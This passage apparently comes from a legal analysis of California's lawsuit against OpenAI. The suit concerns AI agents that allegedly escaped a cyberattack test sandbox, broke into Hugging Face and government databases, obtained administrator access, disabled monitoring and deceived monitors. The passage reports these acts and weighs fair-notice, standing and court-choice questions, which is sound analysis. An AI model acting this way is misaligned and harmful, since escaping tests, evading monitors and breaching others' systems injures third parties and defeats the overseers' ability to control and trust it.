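The nuisance claim needs more than one victim, and California describes several other incidents. It says agents attacked or entered informational websites, foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and databases of code used by many applications. According to International Business Times UK, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

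These incidents show that the problem was not confined to one company, but some are more useful to the state than others. A California court may give little weight to harm to Australians when it decides whether a nuisance affected a community in California. The code databases are better evidence because developers in California and elsewhere build products with the code. If agents had altered it, they could have affected many people who had never heard of OpenAI. The state will need to establish whether the agents changed anything or only looked.

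The state also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Damage to a company's own computers is not a public nuisance, but this incident could help the state prove that OpenAI's controls would not contain the next escape, because an administrator can often change security settings and switch off monitoring.

California also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning shows that people close to the work were worried, but it is a forecast about AI in general. A judge deciding whether there was a nuisance would probably learn more from the records of one escape. The employees would be more useful as witnesses if they had seen particular alerts or objected to particular tests. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI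 of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

### Why the caption does not cite SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and California's nuisance statute but not SB 53, and the Associated Press, NPR and International Business Times UK mention no SB 53 claim in their accounts of the lawsuit. California could still rely on a breach of SB 53 for its claim of an unlawful practice, but it does not seem to be asking for that law's much larger penalty.

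The choice is surprising, because SB 53 was written for companies like OpenAI. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of violating the act, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The text of SB 53 suggests several reasons why Bonta might have avoided it, but these are inferences.

He wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53's enforcement section does not mention injunctions.

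SB 53 also fits the facts poorly. A misleading statement about ordinary sandbox security might fall outside the statute's ban on false statements, and OpenAI could invoke the exemption for honest and reasonable statements, which has no general equivalent in the UCL. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to show that the framework required the missing monitoring during research. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how easily OpenAI can contest the framework's wording.

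A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would probably have to rely on SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers. California alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of this fully explains the omission, because plaintiffs often bring a doubtful claim alongside stronger ones, and a single SB 53 penalty can be 400 times the UCL maximum. The most likely explanation is that Bonta did not yet have the records to prove a breach and did not want to risk an early ruling that narrowed a new law. He could ask to add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's documents support one.

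### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misbehavior by its models since July. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or the company's goals. He had said earlier that OpenAI notified affected organizations and was continuing a broader review of its models' activity. The company also promised more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times.

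These steps could help OpenAI resist an injunction. California courts generally refuse to order a company to stop something it has already stopped and is unlikely to resume. The state's best answer is OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. California also cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, safeguards that were adequate in August might not be enough for the next model.

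Under California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an event to prove that the defendant was negligent or otherwise at fault. Without this rule, a company might delay repairs for fear that they would be used against it. The state can still use OpenAI's repairs for other purposes, such as showing that better isolation was feasible if OpenAI denies it.

The rule protects repairs but not everything a company says about them, so it may not cover OpenAI's public explanations. In August OpenAI wrote that agents "without proper safeguards" could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The state will probably argue that this statement describes OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI can reply that it was warning the whole industry.

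OpenAI's main objection is that California has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. It has a point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta found their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to TecnoAndroid, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, and that one model had uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

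Being singled out is rarely a defense. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could generally order one company to stop a practice without first acting against competitors that did the same thing. A California court would probably give Bonta similar freedom unless OpenAI could show that he targeted it for an improper reason, such as its political views. Bonta has said he is also watching whether the wider industry follows state law.

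The objection is more useful as evidence of what was reasonable. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI used much the same methods as other developers, it can argue that it met the standard of the time.

Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Radios were cheap and already on sale, so the comparison works well for the live monitoring that OpenAI's own researchers had recommended, but less well for a form of isolation that nobody had yet built.

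A comparison between laboratories would also need figures that measure the same thing. OpenAI's 80 incidents are a count of losses of control, while Anthropic's three breached organizations are a count of victims, so the larger number does not show that OpenAI's record is worse. OpenAI may also have run more tests or searched its logs more thoroughly.

A deeper disagreement is about who should pay for protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that society should build "resilience" to AI, much as it made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. California objects to making the public pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. The driving comparison partly supports the state, since regulators also made carmakers fix dangerous cars. It also involves a technology that people have chosen to use, whereas Hugging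 Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

### Has serious harm already happened?

California sued after agents had entered other organizations' systems, so the case is only partly an example of enforcement before harm. If agents read patients' records in the foreign health databases, those patients lost their privacy even if nobody misused the information. The FTC's commissioners treated that kind of exposure as a substantial injury in LabMD's case.

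Besides power grids and hospitals, the state also mentions possible attacks on emergency infrastructure and financial institutions in its lawsuit, according to NPR. The worst harms the state fears have not occurred, so the case belongs in the "near miss or limited intrusion" row of the scale used for toys and AI tests.

California's claims depend on the break-ins to different degrees. If OpenAI falsely promised constant oversight, that promise was deceptive whether or not an agent escaped. The unfairness and nuisance claims would be much weaker without the escapes, because the state would have to persuade a judge that an apparently secure sandbox was likely to fail. A win on those claims would not show that a state can stop a risky test before anything goes wrong.

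If the state is right that agents had already left the test environment in the preceding weeks, someone who knew this could have stopped the tests before Hugging Face became a victim. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, so even a law requiring immediate reports of known escapes might not have alerted the state in time.

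## Giving the firm fair notice

OpenAI could answer California's complaint by arguing that no law specified how well it had to isolate or monitor a test. This would be a fair notice objection, based on the constitutional rule that a state may punish a firm only under a standard the firm could have known. Lawyers also use "notice" for the warning that some statutes require the state to give a company before suing it. Some of those statutes add a cure period, which gives the company time to fix the violation. Attorney General Bonta has to satisfy only the constitutional rule in the OpenAI case, because the UCL doesn't require him to warn a company before suing.

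### How clear a law must be

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little direction that they can enforce it against whomever they choose. Courts expect the most clarity from criminal laws, less from civil laws, and less still from civil laws about business, since companies can study the law before they act.

A penalty punishes a company for what it has already done, so it requires clearer advance warning than an injunction does. An injunction mainly governs what the company does next, and the order itself can serve as the warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had fined General Electric $25,000 over its handling of solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs. The D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its own rule but threw out the fine because the company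 could not have worked out that reading in advance.

A California judge could treat the word "unfair" the same way, refusing to penalize OpenAI for its July tests but ordering it to secure future tests. The order would have to be specific, unlike the FTC's order against LabMD.

Fair notice is a weak defense to a deception claim, because no company needs official guidance to know that it shouldn't claim oversight it doesn't have. It is a better defense to the unfairness and nuisance claims. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), a dispute between competitors, the state supreme court called the older definitions of "unfair" "too amorphous" and said they gave businesses too little guidance. OpenAI could argue that it had no way to know a standard that judges still had not settled for consumer cases. The state's best reply would be to show that the company's testing was unfair under every competing definition.

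### The Wyndham decision

The leading case on fair notice and data security is the Third Circuit's *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times, and the FTC sued it for unfair security practices. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which precautions to take.

Wyndham weakened its position by insisting, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. When judges defer to an agency's reading of a statute, that reading may be stricter than the one they would have chosen, so a company is entitled to know it with "ascertainable certainty". Because Wyndham wanted the judges to interpret the statute themselves, the Third Circuit held that the company was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. It had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

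The court thought the federal unfairness formula was "far from precise" but clear enough for a company to see that it had to compare the probability and size of the harm with the cost of better security. The Constitution did not entitle the company to a law precise enough to eliminate every borderline case.

Wyndham's case was not close on the facts alleged. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep factory-set passwords. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook advising businesses against many of these practices. It had also filed complaints against other companies, including CardSystems Solutions, and the judges listed five allegations from that complaint that closely matched those against Wyndham. They wrote that after the second break-in it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham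 that a court could rule against it.

California can use this reasoning, since its courts don't normally defer to the attorney general's reading of the UCL. Bonta should avoid asking for deference, because if he asks, OpenAI could demand the stricter kind of notice.

But no court decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The judges assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham settled later in 2015 without paying a fine. The judges also noted that severe civil penalties can require a law to be as clear as a criminal statute, but they did not know what remedy Wyndham faced. California wants penalties as well as an injunction, so OpenAI can argue for that stricter standard. The total penalty could be severe if the state counts thousands of violations at $2,500 each.

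Earlier cases also differ in how much warning they give. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that settlements were "of little use", because the companies that settled admitted nothing and mostly promised future improvements. The court found the complaints more helpful, but doubted whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to have read them. This matters for AI testing because states have so far produced complaints and settlements, but hardly any rulings.

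OpenAI could also argue that the legal standard risks arbitrary enforcement. Wyndham raised this danger only in a few sentences of its last brief, and the court declined to consider it. OpenAI already says that California has singled it out, and it could present this as a sign that the standard gives officials too much discretion.

### What a developer could have read by July 2026

AI testing had no single document equivalent to the FTC's data security guidebook. The closest were the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and the Generative AI Profile (2024), two voluntary documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but it does not specify how to contain an agent that is trying to hack its way out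 of a test.

Legislatures have given these documents only a little legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but not to follow any particular one. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company that substantially complies with the NIST profile or another recognized framework is not liable under the state's AI law for a violation that it discovers through its own internal review.

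Older cybersecurity guidance is more specific about containment. NIST's catalog of security controls for federal agencies includes blocking network traffic by default, allowing only approved exceptions, and monitoring systems for attacks. Private companies don't have to follow it, but security engineers know it, and researchers have long studied computer viruses on isolated machines. A judge could conclude, even without a standard written for AI, that a program built to attack computers should not have an unmonitored internet connection.

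Developers' own frameworks give better notice about releasing a model than about testing one. They tend to have less detail on how to confine a model while staff test what it can do, which was the problem in July.

Earlier incidents are the most useful evidence that a firm had notice. In 2024 OpenAI reported that the target server in a hacking exercise had failed to start while its o1 model was being tested. The model exploited a misconfigured tool on the machine running the test, restarted the target and obtained the answer. It did not leave OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI knew from then on that a model might go outside the intended limits of a test to get the answer.

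Each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California counts as notice only from the day OpenAI discovered it, so the total may be weaker evidence than it seems when compared with Wyndham's three break-ins. Incidents at other laboratories count only from the day OpenAI could have learned of them.

OpenAI had reason to keep the agents contained and watched even if, as it might argue, some of the attack was unpredictable. The Associated Press reports that, by the company's account, the agents used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody could have warned OpenAI about that particular flaw, but finding unknown flaws is one of the things a cyberattack evaluation measures.

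California claims that the attack was foreseeable. This resembles the language of *Wyndham*, but to defeat a fair-notice defense, the state must show that OpenAI could foresee a court finding its testing unlawful. Proof that OpenAI could foresee an attack would help, because the size of a risk affects whether ignoring it is unfair.

By July 2026, the available guidance was probably specific enough to support a penalty for a basic failure, such as leaving an agent with hacking tools unmonitored on an open connection, or repeating a test unchanged after an escape. It was not specific enough to penalize a developer for choosing one respectable test of dangerous capabilities over another, or for stopping at a different score. Disputes over how many people should watch a test, or how far to trust an AI system to monitor it, fall in between, and a court could more fairly resolve them with an order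 about future tests than with a penalty.

### A standard the firm wrote itself

A developer can hardly claim that it didn't know a standard it wrote. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, publishes a framework promising that two engineers will watch every cyberattack test, then runs one overnight unattended. If Larkfield is a large developer, SB 53 makes failing to comply with its framework a violation, so the company knew both what it had promised and that breaking the promise was illegal.

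Outside SB 53, a company's own rule is only evidence, but in an unfairness case it is strong evidence that the company had notice. A company that has written down a risk and an affordable precaution has already made much of the comparison a court would make.

The argument is weakest when the wording is ambiguous, as in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI. Larkfield has notice of its own words but not of every meaning a prosecutor might later give them. The state could look for evidence of how Larkfield's staff understood the promise before the dispute. If they had always assigned two engineers to overnight research runs, the company knew "every cyberattack test" included those runs. If the staff had disagreed, a judge could adopt the stricter reading for future tests without penalizing Larkfield for the earlier one.

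Revisions create a second difficulty. If Larkfield drops the two-engineer rule in April and publishes its reasons, an unwatched test in May does not break the framework, though the old rule is still useful evidence that Larkfield once considered the precaution practical. If Larkfield instead drops the rule in June, after the test, the revision should not protect the firm.

The FTC took a similar view of Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but it later changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old promise. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004, so no court tested the theory.

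Some frameworks also allow exceptions. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A state relying on the framework would have to check whether OpenAI had used that exception before the test in question.

### Letters and advisories from attorneys general

An attorney general can give companies notice by telling them how the office reads the law. In January 2025, Bonta published two legal advisories on AI, one of them for health care. The general advisory explained that the UCL and other existing laws apply to AI, and it warned companies against unfounded claims that a system is accurate or meets industry standards. The advisory helps in a case about false statements on testing but offers little guidance on how to isolate a model.

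Forty-four attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other AI companies in August 2025 about chatbots that had sexualized conversations with children. They warned that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. The next month, Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings said in their letter to OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked and that they expected it to improve them. In December, a large group of attorneys general asked AI companies to test models before release for responses that flatter users or encourage their delusions.

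After these letters, OpenAI could not claim to be surprised that states regarded AI safety as a legal matter. But the letters were about people talking to chatbots. A company could have met every request in them and still run a cyberattack test in a poorly isolated sandbox.

Fifteen attorneys general gave OpenAI much clearer notice in their letter of 3 August 2026, which named the kind of hacking evaluation they wanted it to stop. The letter can't support a penalty for a test in July, but if OpenAI ran a similar test in September with the same weak controls, it would struggle to argue that it lacked notice.

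None of these documents is law, so a company does not commit a violation by ignoring an advisory or a letter, and an attorney general can't use one to add a duty that the legislature left out. Courts decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court gave no weight to a state labor agency's written policy because the agency had adopted it without the required public process. But the court could still enforce the wage rules that the policy interpreted, based on its own reading of them.

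A letter can still serve as evidence. The Third Circuit noted that courts have treated an agency's opinion letter as a sufficient public statement of the agency's views, even under the stricter standard of notice. A letter also makes it easier to show that a later violation was willful, which can increase the penalty.

It is risky to let officials create notice just by sending a letter. They can write about anything, without hearing from the public or explaining which law they rely on, and a company may obey a bad request because it fears a lawsuit. Courts should therefore give more weight to a letter that identifies the conduct and the law than to a general warning to be careful.

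### When a state must warn before suing

Some legislatures require the attorney general to warn a company before suing. Under Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, he must identify the provisions he thinks the company has violated and then wait 60 days. The company can prevent a suit by correcting the violation, documenting the correction and changing its policies to avoid a repeat. If it doesn't, it faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. The 60-day wait applies even to uncurable violations.

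This law would seldom apply to a dangerous experiment. It mostly prohibits intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage suicide or crime, and it requires no safety tests. The attorney general also can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. One provision does encourage testing, since a company is not liable for a violation it discovers by attacking its own system.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and education. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a company 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general considers a cure possible. He can skip the cure period if he can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many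 cure periods he offered and how many companies failed to use them. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

The new Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In April the state agreed not to enforce the earlier act or investigate violations until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

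General consumer statutes usually require a shorter warning or none. Even when a company is warned, it can't always avoid enforcement by correcting the problem. The Texas consumer statute in Justia's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025) lets the state continue its case even if the company stops the conduct after the state contacts it. The state's privacy law, by contrast, gives companies a 30-day cure period, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*.

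| Law | What the state must do before suing | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | Give written notice and 60 days to cure | None |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Give notice and 60 days to cure, if a cure is possible | Knowing or repeated violations |
| Texas privacy law | Give written notice and 30 days to cure | None |
| Texas consumer protection statute | Contact the company at least 7 days earlier | Emergencies, or a risk that the company will destroy records or evade service |
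| Massachusetts consumer protection statute | Give 5 days' notice and a chance to confer | Requests for a temporary restraining order |
| California's UCL and SB 53 | Nothing | Not applicable |

Differences in required notice affect which law a state chooses. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging deceptive safety marketing and failures to protect young users. The state relied on consumer protection laws, according to *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026). Those laws required seven days' notice, while a claim under the state's AI law would have required 60.

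### A five-day test and a 60-day wait

Suppose a state adopts safety rules for AI tests and gives companies 60 days to fix violations. One company, Larkfield, runs a new five-day cyberattack test every week in a sandbox with an open route to the internet.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Further tests begun since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield starts a test | – |
| 3 March | An engineer alerts the attorney general, who sends a notice that day | 0 |
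| 5 March | The test ends | 0 |
| 10 March | The state could sue under a 7-day rule | 1 |
| 2 April | The state could sue under a 30-day rule | 4 |
| 2 May | The state can sue under the 60-day rule | 8 |

Larkfield could finish eight more tests before the state could ask a judge to stop them. If each test had a 1 in 100 chance of a breakout, the chance of at least one would be about 8 percent. Larkfield could then close the connection on 1 May, send in its paperwork and avoid the suit. Without a cure rule, the attorney general could ask for a temporary restraining order on 3 March, while the first test was still running.

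A cure period makes more sense for paperwork than for missed evaluations. If Larkfield forgets to publish a summary of its risk assessments, it can publish one within days, and the public gets the information without a lawsuit. Companies also make honest mistakes under new laws, and the chance to correct them reduces the incentive to disclose as little as possible. Larkfield can run a missed evaluation late, but if it has released the model by then, customers have already been exposed to the risk.

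Cure periods also weaken deterrence when violations are hard to detect, because a company that expects to correct its first violation without penalty has less reason to comply before the state finds out. Most tests take place where the state can't see them. California gave companies 30 days to cure violations of its consumer privacy law, but voters removed that right, effective 2023.

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by making the cure period delay penalties but not injunctions. The state could then stop a dangerous test at once, and a company that made an honest mistake could still avoid a penalty by correcting it. Colorado's exception for knowing violations would be a sensible addition, because a company that ignored its engineers' warnings already knew about the problem.

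### Was the notice adequate?

An attorney general deciding whether to seek a penalty can check:

- which law and which version of the company's framework applied on the day of the test;
- whether the company could have foreseen that a court would apply them to research as well as to a released model;
- whether an official body, a recognized standard or the company itself had described the missing precaution in specific terms;
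- which earlier escapes the company knew about, and what it changed after them;
- whether it skipped a basic precaution altogether or made a choice that competent engineers would dispute;
- whether the statute requires a warning or cure period, and whether an exception applies;
- whether an order covering future tests would be fairer than a penalty for past ones.

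## Who may sue, in which court, and within what federal limits

A developer that had fair notice can still argue that the wrong plaintiff sued or that the case belongs in a different court. These arguments usually defeat private plaintiffs who sue before anyone is hurt, but seldom defeat a state enforcing its own law in its own courts. The greater risk for a state is that federal law will displace the statute it relies on.

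### Why private plaintiffs need an injury

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has long read this to require a plaintiff to have a concrete and personal injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

The Court applied this rule to a mere risk of harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, alerted businesses when a customer's name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them, and the Court held that this injured them in much the way defamation would. Five justices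 held that the other 6,332, whose alerts no business had seen, could not recover damages for the risk that one might. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

After *TransUnion*, a private plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, not just that a company broke a federal statute. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit that accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from two news organizations' articles before training on them, because the organizations had shown no such injury (JURIST, *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI*, 2024).

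The Court was less strict about injunctions. A person who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask a federal judge to prevent it. But the person suing must be the one at risk, and hardly anyone can show that an escaped AI agent is about to reach their own computer.

California's UCL instead requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *Kwikset* (2011), the state supreme court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A business that bought an AI model because of a false claim about its testing could make the same argument. A patient at a hospital that an AI agent might attack could not sue under the UCL, because the patient has not lost money or property. The patient could not sue over a public nuisance either, because California allows private plaintiffs to do so only if the nuisance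 has injured them in some special way.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, to freeze the development of frontier AI (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). Such groups now find it harder to sue in federal court because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization can't create an injury by spending money to oppose something. California's courts, however, are more permissive. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state supreme court held that a doctors' group could sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. An AI safety group that had diverted staff to deal with a company's unsafe tests might therefore have standing in a California court but not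 in a federal one.

### A Hawaii resident's suit against OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025 to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted stronger safety measures. His claims included public nuisance and defective design. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI. He described the order he wanted as a pause, during which OpenAI would carry out safety measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to safety research.

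OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit for Hunt's lack of standing without ruling on that argument.

The judge found that none of the harms Hunt alleged was "certainly impending", a phrase the Supreme Court has used in deciding whether a future injury is enough to sue over. The ruling quoted Hunt's own allegations and italicized the uncertain words: jobs *could* face disruption, tourism faced *potential* disruption, and AI systems *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Hunt had also not shown that these dangers would affect him differently from other residents, and in the judge's view his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake.

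The judge also doubted that the order would help, since other companies could keep offering comparable systems in Hawaii. This reasoning would be weaker in a case about testing, because an order to secure OpenAI's sandbox would stop OpenAI's agents from escaping, whatever its competitors did.

Hunt argued that Hawaii's own courts allow people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue to sue. The judge replied that federal courts apply a stricter rule. Hunt might therefore have got further in state court, although he would still have had to prove his claims. The judge let him try again on every claim except one about the state's duty to protect natural resources. By October 2025 he had filed an amended complaint and again asked the court to stop the use of AI in the state, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

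### Why a state needs no injury of its own

A state performs a basic function of government when it enforces its own statute. A prosecutor can charge a thief, and an attorney general can sue a company for deceiving the public, without having lost anything.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III does not bind state courts, so each state decides who may sue in its own courts. California, for example, exempts public prosecutors from the injury requirement in its Unfair Competition Law. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, pointed out that the majority's ruling would leave some claims to state courts alone.

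If Bonta had filed Hunt's complaint in a California court, Bonta's lack of a personal stake would not have been grounds to dismiss it. But to win on unfairness or nuisance, he would still have had to prove that the danger was real and serious, and the complaint's weak allegations about what "could" or "may" happen would not have been enough.

### When a state sues on behalf of its residents

When a state has no statute of its own to enforce, it can try to sue *parens patriae*, based on its interest in its residents' well-being.

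The leading case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico sued apple growers in Virginia, alleging that they broke federal law by turning away Puerto Rican workers in favor of temporary workers from Jamaica. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed even though it involved only 787 jobs. It held that a state must have an interest of its own, beyond the interests of particular people, and that the health and economic well-being of its residents in general can be such an interest. The Court set no minimum number of victims, and it counted indirect effects. It said one helpful sign of a sufficient interest is that the state would probably try to address the injury by passing a law.

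The damage to Hugging Face would not by itself give a state standing under *Snapp*, because the company can sue for itself. The threat to the state's hospitals, banks and other networks would be a stronger basis. California could cite SB 53 to show that it treats catastrophic AI risk as a matter for legislation.

A state needs *parens patriae* mainly in federal court, when it relies on judge-made law or on a federal statute that gives it no specific right to sue. In 1907, for example, Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court that it could stop copper smelters in Tennessee from sending sulfur fumes across the border. An attorney general outside California could try a similar suit against a developer whose agents kept breaking into computers in his state. California doesn't need the theory for its UCL claim against OpenAI, because the statute authorizes the suit.

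### If the attorney general does nothing

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and he might decline to sue because he lacks staff, has already reached an agreement with the company, or disagrees with the law. Courts generally won't order a prosecutor to bring a case, so a large developer could break its safety framework and pay nothing under SB 53. If the company punished an engineer for reporting the breach, she could sue over the punishment but not over the breach.

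California's local prosecutors can partly fill this gap with more general laws.

| Plaintiff | SB 53 penalty | UCL claim | Public nuisance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes, without an injury | Yes |
| District attorney | No | Yes, without an injury | Yes, for a nuisance in the county |
| City attorney of San Francisco or a very large city | No | Yes, without an injury | Yes, for a nuisance in the city |
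| Private person or company | No | Only after losing money or property, and without penalties | Only after a special injury |

Under the *Abbott* decision, a district attorney can seek UCL penalties for violations throughout California, so one county's office could bring a case about a test that affected the whole state. Some local offices have already brought cases involving AI. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used the UCL to sue the operators of websites that turn photographs of real people into fake nude images.

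A local office would find a sandbox case harder because it would need the same logs and experts as the attorney general but have a smaller budget. It would also have to prove deception, unfairness or a nuisance, or persuade a judge that it may use the UCL to enforce SB 53. If the attorney general did not sue, a company that ran a sound test but broke a specific promise in its framework might therefore face no lawsuit. The legislature could fix this by letting large local offices sue whenever the attorney general has not acted within a set time, but several prosecutors might then read the same vague framework differently.

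### Why companies want federal court

When a state sues a company in state court, the company may try to remove the case, meaning transfer it to federal court. Federal judges serve for life, while California's trial judges face elections. Federal judges also examine the facts in a complaint more strictly before letting a case proceed. And the federal courts can send similar cases from around the country to one judge for the early stages. That would help OpenAI because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the eight states that sued it in October made the same core allegation in eight different state courts.

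A company that a state has sued under state law cannot use most of the routes to federal court. One route is for disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so its lawsuit does not qualify.

*Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) arose when Mississippi sued makers of liquid crystal displays for fixing prices, seeking penalties and restitution for its own purchases and its residents'. A 2005 federal law lets defendants move certain "mass actions" involving the claims of at least 100 people to federal court. The companies argued that the law applied because Mississippi's shoppers were the real plaintiffs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the state was the only plaintiff. A state can therefore seek refunds for thousands of customers without losing its choice of court.

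A company can also remove a case to federal court if it arises under federal law, but the federal issue must generally be part of the state's own claim. A federal defense, such as preemption, isn't enough. California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court relies on state law. If Bonta used a breach of a federal statute as the "unlawful" practice in his UCL claim, OpenAI could argue that the case now arose under federal law. That risk is modest, since in *Nevada v. Bank of America* (2012) the federal appeals court for the western states sent a consumer case back to state court even though Nevada's complaint referred to a federal mortgage program and a federal debt-collection law. But a state computer-crime law would work just as well for Bonta's claim and wouldn't give OpenAI that argument.

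An AI company's best route to federal court may be a law that lets anyone who acted under a federal officer's direction move a case there. Developers have let government bodies test their models, and some do military work. If a federal agency directed a test that went wrong, the developer would have a plausible ground for moving the case. Holding a federal contract or following federal regulations would not be enough. An investigator should therefore find out early who asked for the test.

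Removal can also put a company in an awkward position over standing, because the party that removes a case must show that the federal court has jurisdiction, including that the state has a sufficient injury. OpenAI would have to argue that its conduct injured California, or at least California's interest in having people obey its laws. That interest would probably satisfy Article III, at least for penalties and an injunction. If the judge disagreed, he would have to return the case to state court instead of dismissing it, and removal would only have delayed the case by some months.

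A company can instead sue the attorney general in federal court and ask a judge to declare the state's law unconstitutional. It has to move quickly because, under a doctrine that began with *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal judges usually refuse to interfere once a state has started an enforcement case. This helps explain why xAI challenged AI laws in California and Colorado before either state had tried to enforce them.

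### Companies and tests in other states

A court can hear almost any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. For OpenAI, those states are Delaware and California. In any other state, the claim must relate to something the company did in or toward that state.

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has its headquarters in Texas, tests its models on computers in Ohio and sells them nationwide. California can easily sue over a false system card for a model that Larkfield sells to Californians. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let a Montana court hear a case about a crash in Montana, even though Ford had first sold the car in another state. The Court's reason was that Ford served the Montana market for that model.

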